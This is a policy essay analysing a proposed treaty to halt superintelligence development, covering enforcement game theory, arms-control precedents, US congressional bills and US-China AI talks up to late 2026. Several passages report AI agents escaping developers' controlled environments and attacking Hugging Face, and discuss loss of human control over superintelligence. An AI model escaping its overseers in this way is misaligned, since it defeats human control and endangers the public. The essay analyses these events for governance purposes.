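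Suppose ten countries each conduct one run with a 2 percent risk and a prize of 1, and one country's success does not hurt the others. Each gains about 0.6 from its own run but loses about 3.6 from the risk the other nine create. All would be better off under a ban, but each would prefer to be the only exception. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, and fear of the catastrophe doesn't solve it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be did little harm to cooperation. For AI, expert disagreement about whether a catastrophe would mean extinction may therefore matter less than the fact that no expert can say which system would cause it.

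A treaty can set an exact limit, but the draft's compute limit includes a safety margin, so a country that slightly exceeded it would almost certainly survive. Other governments therefore have to punish such violations.

A moratorium on dangerous AI would be easier to sustain than a climate agreement in one way and harder in another. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost and receives a small share of the benefit, whereas a country that trains a dangerous AI creates the whole risk and can remove it by stopping. But if one country pollutes too much, others can partly make up for it by polluting less, while no amount of restraint by the other signatories can make up for one that builds an uncontrollable superintelligence.

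An accident may not frighten governments into cooperating. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can escape from a developer, but it gave governments little idea of how much more capable a system would have to be to kill people. Hurlstone and colleagues' warning experiment suggests that a warning this vague may change very little.

### Chips, trade and the ozone precedent

The first penalty for staying out of the treaty would be losing access to chips. Under If Anyone Builds It's draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders. Members would also need permission to sell outsiders any other chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but the agency would assess how likely a buyer was to leave the treaty before approving a sale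 of chipmaking machines.

The threat to cut off sales of AI chips is fairly credible because a few countries control the supply and can withhold it without risking a war. But a country can keep using the chips it already has, so a cutoff is much better at delaying a future project than at stopping a current one. It is also weaker against China, which makes its own AI chips.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best precedent for this approach. Its members agreed to restrict trade in those chemicals with non-members, and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it. According to the OECD, it was the first treaty to use trade measures within such a comprehensive system. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, notes that the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste contain similar rules. Barrett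 and Dannenberg cite Montreal's trade restrictions as the kind of enforcement countries need when they don't know where a danger begins.

However, industry soon had substitutes for most of the chemicals banned by the ozone treaty, so governments gave up little by joining. They would have no legal substitute for a superintelligence that could cure diseases or win wars. Cheating on the ozone treaty also does damage slowly. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for about five years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell, and the ozone layer kept recovering. A secret AI project that went unnoticed for five years would probably have finished by then.

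Broader sanctions are less dependable. The draft treaty lists trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (2015), Eichner and Pethig found in simulations that an embargo stabilised an agreement only under some conditions, and that it can be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. Barrett warned in 2008 that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Members can also appeal to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

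Rewards can also help deter cheating. The Montreal Protocol helped poorer countries pay for the transition, and an AI treaty could give its members chips and approved medical systems. A member caught cheating would lose these benefits, so their value counts towards *K*. Losing benefits worth 0.2 would be enough to deter a government that saw a 2 percent risk and an 80 percent chance of being stopped. Deterring a government that saw no risk would take a further penalty of 0.05.

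### The countries that stayed outside the nuclear treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. If Anyone Builds It notes that people generally credit the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states down. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons. North Korea signed, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. UN sanctions have not persuaded it to disarm.

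India was punished less severely. Its first nuclear test, in 1974, led other countries to tighten their controls on nuclear exports, but in 2008 they agreed, at the urging of the United States, to sell it civilian nuclear technology, though it still hadn't signed the NPT. Governments are reluctant to punish a country they need as a customer or an ally, and a government that planned to defy an AI treaty might reasonably expect the same leniency.

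The NPT has had four failures among nearly 200 countries. That is a good record for a nuclear treaty, since a new nuclear state makes the world more dangerous without ending it. *If Anyone Builds It* compares a single superintelligence built outside a moratorium treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and by that standard the NPT's record would be a disaster. If ten outsiders could build superintelligence and each had only a 5 percent chance of trying and succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 40 percent.

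The NPT also let five countries keep the weapons that all other members gave up, which has caused resentment ever since. An AI moratorium would bind the leading powers too, so it would give outsiders less reason to complain.

### Force with a treaty and without one

Sanctions might not stop some governments, so the draft treaty also permits force. Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence, or plans to do so imminently, may take "protective actions" against a member or an outsider. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, members must try sanctions and diplomacy first. They must limit harm to civilians and may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping.

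MIRI presents the article as a way to avoid war. In its view, states that understand the danger may attack a superintelligence project whether or not a treaty exists, and inspections, talks and sanctions give them something to try first. The treaty requires members to assist reasonable measures against outsiders, or at least not obstruct them. It doesn't oblige members to attack anyone, and most would probably leave the fighting to others.

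In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a scheme that needs no treaty. They argued that a state trying to build superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation would deter the attempt. They named the scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then strikes on data centres.

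| | Article XII | Mutual sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What provokes an attack | Credible evidence of a superintelligence project that breaks the treaty | A rival's judgement that a project threatens its security |
| Who decides | Any member | Any rival |
| Steps before force | Sanctions and diplomacy, except in an emergency | Whatever the rival chooses |
| How the target can end it | Stop, and have inspectors confirm it | Stop, and hope the rival can tell |
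| Review | By the treaty's council, afterwards | None |

Mutual sabotage could work even if Beijing and Washington never reached an agreement, because each state acts only when its own interests require it. But a government that wants to comply has no agreed limit to stay under and no inspectors to vouch for it. It also has a reason to bury its data centres or scatter its chips, which makes a later project harder to stop.

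Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could reliably eliminate a rival's programme. Other researchers are divided on this, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their reply to the scheme "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI is harder to count than missiles and that estimates of its abilities are often wrong. A government might therefore attack a project that posed no immediate danger, or wait too long to attack one that did.

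### Threatening a nuclear power

A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed rival is credible only if the attacker would rather carry it out than let the rival finish. In the earlier game, a government that lets a rival build loses 1.38 if the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent and 2.9 if it is 10 percent. If a nuclear war would mean a loss of 10, half the loss from extinction, and the attack were certain to end the project, attacking would be worthwhile when the chance of nuclear war was below 14 percent at the lower risk of catastrophe and below 29 percent at the higher. If the attack had only an even chance of success, both limits would halve.

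Penalties can thus restrain a government that doubts the danger, but only if the governments threatening them take the danger seriously or are very afraid of losing. In this example, a government that considered defeat as bad as extinction would attack even if nuclear war were certain to follow. Its threat would be highly credible, but such a government would also be the most likely to start a war over a misunderstanding.

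Article XII is meant to reduce that danger by having members promise not to retaliate against a measured attack or treat it as a provocation. A government under attack might not keep that promise, especially if it thought the accusation false, and a government outside the treaty would never have made it. The article also cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that training an AI is an armed attack.

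The drafters' claim that states might attack anyway is more plausible when the target is weak. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007, and neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Force could therefore help keep smaller outsiders from building, but it is much less useful between the United States and China. A strike on chip production could be especially dangerous, since many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, whose disputed status could already lead the two powers into war.

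A safer threat for the two powers is to start building again. In the earlier game, an open race at a 2 percent risk is worth −0.4 to each side. If a cheat has an 80 percent chance of being caught, what happens after it is caught must be worth less than −0.145 to it to deter cheating. The threat of a race is therefore enough if the cheat's head start gives it at most about a 63 percent chance of winning. The threat is also believable, as it is in RAND's game. But carrying it out ends the moratorium and creates the danger that the treaty was meant to prevent.

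### Who would restrain the enforcers

An agency able to stop every AI project in the world might itself become oppressive. Critics of global enforcement, such as Dean Ball, could object to much of the draft treaty. It would allow the agency to interview people who had worked on restricted research, monitor their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in organisations it considered risky. The drafters also suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

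One reply is that the agency would have no army or police. It would collect information, and member states would prosecute researchers and punish other states. This makes a world dictatorship run by inspectors unlikely, but it wouldn't protect scientists in a country whose government already abuses its police powers. That government could now claim an international duty to watch them.

The closest monitoring might affect few people. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a 2025 estimate by David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing power to develop a frontier model. But the draft also allows monitoring of the far larger number of people who work in adjacent areas.

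Powerful states could also misuse Article XII. The attacker decides for itself whether its evidence is credible, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. On paper, the article's ban on changing a government would forbid a repeat. But in MIRI's version the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself, leaving other countries exposed to both.

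Supporters can reply that whoever won a race and kept control of a superintelligence would have far more power than an inspectorate with a register of chips. This is a strong answer to people who want to race, but not to those who would slow development without giving anyone a monopoly.

The power to grant exemptions may be the most dangerous part of the design. The draft in If Anyone Builds It lets two-thirds of the council authorise training runs above the limit for purposes such as medicine or safety testing. A coalition that controlled those votes could allow its own members training runs that it denied to everyone else. MIRI's version makes this harder by requiring American and Chinese inspectors to approve each monitored run, though the two governments could still collude.

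Governments could also require an independent body to examine the evidence before any attack. That would make a false accusation less likely to start a war, but if the body took two weeks to decide, a 12-day training run would already be over.

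## Whether governments believe the danger and can act on it

Governments contain many people who disagree about the danger and the benefits of superintelligence, though the argument for a treaty treats each government as one person weighing the two. A treaty can fail because leaders don't believe that superintelligence is dangerous, or because leaders who do believe it can't get their own country to stop. A refusal by leaders who believe in the danger would be much stronger evidence against the argument than a refusal by leaders who don't, because a government that understood the danger might still sign.

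### One state, many decision-makers

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways. He explained it first as the choices of two rational actors, the United States and the Soviet Union, then as the output of large organisations following their routines, and finally as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs and aims.

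Organisational routines explain some government actions that strategy doesn't. The Soviet Union meant to keep its missile deployment in Cuba secret, but its crews laid out the sites much as they did at home and left them uncamouflaged, so American analysts could recognise them in aerial photographs.

A state could also break a moratorium without its leader deciding to. President Nixon ordered the destruction of America's toxin weapons in 1970, but a Senate committee learned in 1975 that CIA employees had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison. An AI laboratory or a military programme might similarly continue forbidden work, and a rival state that found out would struggle to tell whether the country's leader had approved it.

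A government has no single estimate of the danger, so whether it signs depends partly on which officials take part in the decision and how they settle disagreements. In the earlier game, with victory worth 1 and extinction worth −20, a state keeps a mutual halt if *q*, the chance of catastrophe, is above 4.8 percent. Suppose five senior officials put *q* at 0, 1, 4, 10 and 30 percent. A president who averaged their estimates would get 9 percent and keep the halt, but if the officials voted, they would choose to build by three to two.

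The missile crisis also complicates the premise that governments put their citizens' survival first. President Kennedy blockaded Cuba even though, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen, he thought the chance that the Soviet Union would go all the way to war was between one in three and even. He valued American lives, but he thought that backing down would be dangerous too. A president who feared both superintelligence and a Chinese victory could accept a very high risk for the same reason.

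### Winning the vote at home

A leader who wants a treaty has to negotiate with the other country and with people at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A country's "win-set" is his term for the agreements that would win approval at home. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

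Suppose the US Senate would ratify only a training limit of 10^26 FLOP or higher, because a lower one would hurt American companies, and China's leaders would accept only a limit of 10^25 FLOP or lower, because they think a higher one favours the country with more chips. The two countries could not agree on a limit, even though both want a halt.

Putnam distinguished a government that cheats from one that promises in good faith but can't deliver. President Clinton signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, and the Senate rejected it three years later by 51 votes to 48. The United States kept to its own moratorium on explosive tests for more than two decades afterwards, so a failed ratification doesn't always end restraint. But the United States gave up little by not testing, since it had already carried out more than 1,000 tests.

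The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. No party has held two-thirds of the seats since 1967, so a treaty needs votes from both parties. Its supporters also have to persuade senators who are less worried than average. If senators held the same range of opinions as the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, the 34th least worried senator would cast the deciding vote. That senator would put the risk between 1 percent, the survey's 25th percentile, and 10 percent, its median.

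A president could instead ask for ordinary majorities in both houses, as Nixon did in 1972 for an interim limit on nuclear missiles. The president probably couldn't avoid Congress altogether, because American law requires either a treaty or new legislation before the country accepts militarily significant limits on its arms. A moratorium that covered military AI would probably count as such a limit.

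Leaving a treaty is much easier than joining one. American presidents pulled out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, all without a Senate vote. A 20-year halt would span five presidential terms. If the chance of withdrawal were 10 percent in each term, the chance of the United States staying for the full 20 years would be only 59 percent. Beijing would have to consider this before it gave up anything it could not quickly rebuild.

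One government's actions can also make a treaty easier to pass in another country. If China publicly offered to stop dangerous AI development, American senators would find it harder to object that a halt would give China the lead. Some of them might then vote for a treaty without becoming any more worried about superintelligence.

### Who pays for a halt

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a large group whose members each have little influence. A halt to AI development would set up this kind of contest. The companies know what they would lose. In a press release published by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, their critics in Congress say the companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars.

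The public has far more at stake in total than the companies. At the earlier figure of $100,000 a person, removing a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $34 trillion to about 340 million Americans, at least 30 times any investment below $1 trillion. But the companies can hire lobbyists, while most people have little reason to organise, because they can't buy the lower risk individually and one person's letter to a senator will hardly change the result.

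Short terms in office make this worse. A president who halted development would face lower share prices and angry companies before the next election, and if the halt prevented a catastrophe, nobody could prove that it had been necessary. But a leader who expects superintelligence to cause a catastrophe within a few years also expects to be among the victims, which is not true of most slow environmental dangers. Short terms should therefore matter less the sooner leaders expect the catastrophe.

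Some heads of AI companies support government oversight, but that doesn't mean they support a ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Donald Trump's resistance to government oversight put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court could enforce it, and its commitments wouldn't stop a company from training a more powerful model.

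Some employees go further than their employers. The Los Angeles Times quotes two who endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking only for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the present course.

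Someone who expects a catastrophe might still work for a company that could cause it, because one engineer's resignation does little to slow the race, while a law would stop every American company at once. Scholz's position is consistent with a trust dilemma. People who sign such statements are not a random sample of AI employees, so their views don't show how common this position is.

### Public opinion

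Most Americans say they would accept slower AI development. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025. They asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed.

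In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for this policy, which may have influenced how it framed the questions, but Gallup's result points the same way.

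Both surveys took place before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so they may understate present concern. Their questions about accepting a slowdown also didn't mention its drawbacks. A voter who prefers safety to speed may not support a slowdown that reduces the value of their pension, or a halt that China refuses to join. A senator also has to judge whether voters who support a halt care enough to base their vote on it, which the percentages don't measure.

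### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban any AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules and begun reviewing models.

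The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says the bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and compares them to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies could lose their permission to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property.

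The bill's hardest clause to interpret lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. One is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors claim in their press release that existing models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw today's frontier systems. Tom's Guide says it wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both could be right, since many chatbots do no AI research, but the bill would probably ban the most capable models, which are also the ones companies have spent the most to develop.

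The Los Angeles Times said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and Tom's Guide reported that it was still in committee. But its lack of progress is weak evidence that the US would reject a treaty. The bill would stop American companies immediately and make it US policy to seek agreements with other countries. A senator who feared both superintelligence and losing to China could reasonably vote against the bill but for a treaty that stopped both countries at the same time.

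After the November midterm elections, Casar proposed a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. According to Reason, he called for it the day after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. He later told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on this might even win some Republican votes.

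In Putnam's terms, Casar was looking for a proposal inside the win-set. But the part he kept is one of the hardest to write into law. *Reason* notes that the original bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it.

Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, any such bill would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. He told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

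### Worry and ambition in both parties

Some politicians in both major US parties are concerned about superintelligence. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make the government test advanced AI systems. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the testing programme would help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence or escape human control. It would also provide options to prevent or manage superintelligence, including nationalisation.

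MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill for requiring developers to give the government almost all the information about their most advanced systems before deployment. The bill might give officials better evidence about *q*, and the argument for a treaty depends on what they believe about it. The bill would not stop anyone from building such a system.

Both parties also want America to lead in AI. In November 2025 three Democratic and three Republican senators sponsored a resolution whose title calls for America to achieve and maintain "artificial intelligence dominance" (Congress Docket, *S.Res. 490*, 2025). It went to the Committee on Foreign Relations (BillTrack50, 2025), which would also be the first to consider a treaty. One sponsor, Jeanne Shaheen, was then the committee's senior Democrat. The sponsors could still support a halt to superintelligence, but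 they are likely to ask first how a treaty would affect the American lead.

| Measure | What it would do | Main backers | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | An independent and a Democrat | Binding if passed |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Require disclosure and testing | A Republican and a Democrat | Binding if passed |
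| Resolution on AI dominance | Endorse an American lead | Three senators from each party | None |
| White House accord | Add company controls and outside audits | Trump and six companies | None |

Support is narrower for measures that would restrain the companies more. Accidents have shifted opinion a little. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties, citing AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments, asked their leaders in September to speed up AI oversight bills, though they did not ask for a halt.

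Allison's second model gives one reason to take the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence seriously even if the ban fails. The agencies that now use AI have a clear interest in its progress, and none has a moratorium as its main job. The United States had a similar problem with nuclear weapons until 1961, when Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave arms control a permanent staff and later played a large part in negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

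### Easier ratification in Britain and Canada

British ministers can ratify most treaties unless Parliament objects within 21 sitting days, and Canada's cabinet can ratify treaties without a vote in Parliament. A prime minister who believed in the danger could therefore join a moratorium far more easily than an American president.

British campaigners have concentrated on persuading legislators. Miotti's group, ControlAI, drafted Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The law firm warns that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. It can still draw attention and make ministers take a public position. But a treaty that Britain and Canada joined without the United States or China would leave the leading developers free to continue.

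### How little outsiders know about China

China has had no presidential term limit since 2018, and nobody expects the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which ratifies treaties, to reject one that Xi Jinping supports. Xi could therefore keep a promise more easily than an American president could. But it is much harder to find out what he thinks about superintelligence.

At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for it to be safe and controllable. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and officials use it for anything from faulty software to threats against Communist Party rule, so his remarks don't show that he fears losing control of a superintelligence. Four months later, his government published a plan to spread AI through most of the economy.

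China isn't a single decision-maker either. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described ministries and provinces bargaining over large energy projects, with national leaders often unable to impose a decision. Xi has centralised power since then, but provinces still compete for investment and ministries have their own priorities. Outsiders see few of these disputes because there are no contested votes and officials rarely criticise policy in public.

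China's response to Covid-19 is some evidence about how its government weighs lives against growth. For almost three years it accepted heavy economic losses to keep infections down. In December 2022 it abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks, without explaining why, and probably more than a million people died over the following months. An American negotiator could cite the years of restrictions to argue that China would keep to a moratorium, or the sudden reversal to argue that it would not.

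### Disbelief or inability

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that a government that understood the threat would want a treaty, so Trump's promise to encourage superintelligence doesn't refute them. Common Dreams judged from his speech that he didn't know "superintelligence" had a specific meaning. He wanted official documents to replace "artificial" with "super" because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. If he uses "superintelligence" as a more flattering name for AI, his promise doesn't show that he weighed the danger and accepted it.

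The political obstacles would remain if he changed his mind, but they would be smaller if many other people changed theirs too. The two-thirds rule, the short terms and the lobbyists matter most when people disagree about the threat. Congress resisted entering the Second World War for two years, but declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, with only one vote against.

The evidence mainly shows that the argument's premise about belief is unmet. It also shows that meeting the premise would take more than convincing a president, because 34 sceptical senators can reject the treaty and the next president can leave it. The danger would have to be clear to people in both parties, and stay clear for as long as the halt lasted. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July left plenty of room for disagreement, unlike Pearl Harbor, after which nobody doubted that Japan had attacked.

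## What Washington and Beijing have agreed and refused

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023. They have agreed to keep humans in charge of some military decisions and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. None of these agreements is binding, and as of early December 2026 there is no public sign that the two governments have negotiated a halt.

Washington and Beijing's offers and refusals are some evidence of how they see the race. If each government would stop as long as the other did, as in a trust dilemma, they would probably offer to halt on that condition and ask for inspections. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would refuse any limit on development that they couldn't enforce, but they might still accept agreements that required little of them.

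### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the two leaders authorised talks.

The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the paper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The delegation quickly turned to export controls, the American rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

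Sullivan thinks the Chinese government was less convinced of AI's most extreme risks than the American government was. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts this. He says Chinese researchers follow American AI closely, and that China trails because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different path. Better evidence of the danger might change Beijing's position if Sullivan is right, but if Remler is, Beijing may already have understood the danger and still cared more about chips. Both men are American, and Chinese participants might describe the meeting differently.

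Biden and Xi reached their first agreement on military AI in Lima in November 2024. The Los Angeles Times describes it as a promise to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The White House statement was narrower and affirmed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that wording, an AI system could still analyse radar warnings or recommend targets. The agreement had no means of verification, and inspectors would have needed access to some of each country's most secret software. It probably required neither side to change its plans, since neither had much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war.

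### Claude Mythos Preview and the Beijing summit

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found it uninterested. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model extremely good at breaking into computer systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May.

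China announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI, but the White House did not confirm it, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Trump said only that they had discussed "guardrails". The think tank CSIS judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls. China may therefore have wanted talks on AI partly for reasons unrelated to safety.

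### The incident channel

The next talks on AI took place during trade consultations in September (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). Xi then visited the White House on 24 September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The dialogue is about AI in general, and its name uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

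The channel does not limit what anyone may build. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

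A government could easily hide an accident that stayed inside its own laboratories. It would have some reason to, because a report would reveal a weakness and something about what its AI can do. But if governments did report such accidents, each would learn more about how often AI systems escape control, which might change its estimate of the danger.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a binding agreement in 1971 to notify each other of accidents that could set off a nuclear weapon. Eight months later they signed their first limits on nuclear missiles. But they had been negotiating those limits since 1969, so this sequence doesn't show that a notification agreement leads to arms control.

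Communication channels can also fail in a crisis. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

### What happened in November

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI. He expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he also said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen.

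Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met there on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or published results from one. Officials may have met privately during the summit. China's account of the leaders' meeting promised more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

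Bessent announced the most specific result in a television interview the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The second rule is narrower, because many military decisions are not major actions. VOA reported that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

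Both militaries want to use more AI. In September, the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the understanding, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approved each recommendation within seconds would arguably satisfy Bessent's description.

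| Meeting | Result | Binding? | What it limited | What anyone could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woodside, November 2023 | Agreement to talk | No | Nothing | Whether talks happened |
| Geneva, May 2024 | None | – | Nothing | – |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | No | Automated decisions to use nuclear weapons | Almost nothing |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to talk, by China's account | No | Nothing | Whether talks happened |
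| Washington, September 2026 | Incident channel and dialogue | No | Nothing | Whether the other side sent warnings |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human control over military decisions | No, and unwritten | Major military actions without a human | Nothing so far |

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" but that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A halt would almost certainly destroy that much. The Los Angeles Times put the value of OpenAI alone at close to $800 billion in May, and much of that depends on future models.

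The two militaries have made more regular progress on older dangers. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Even on these dangers, work on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow because officials in Washington disagree.

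### What the leaders say

Trump has spoken of AI both as a race to win and as something to watch. In mid-September he called warnings of an AI threat a "sick conspiracy", CBS News reported. Xi warned in June about "loss of control" of the technology and said in July that countries should work together to keep it under human control. But the Chinese government rejects calls to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, says Beijing sees such calls as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance".

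| Subject | Trump | Xi and his government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The danger | A "sick conspiracy" in September, but AI "may be too super" in November | AI could escape human control |
| Slowing down | "Whoever wins SI wins" | A slowdown would serve American dominance |
| International rules | Against "globalist regulation", but open to moderate rules agreed with Xi | For cooperation to keep AI under human control |

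Xi sounds more worried than Trump, but a government could call for "human control" of AI and still try to build a superintelligence that it expected to control.

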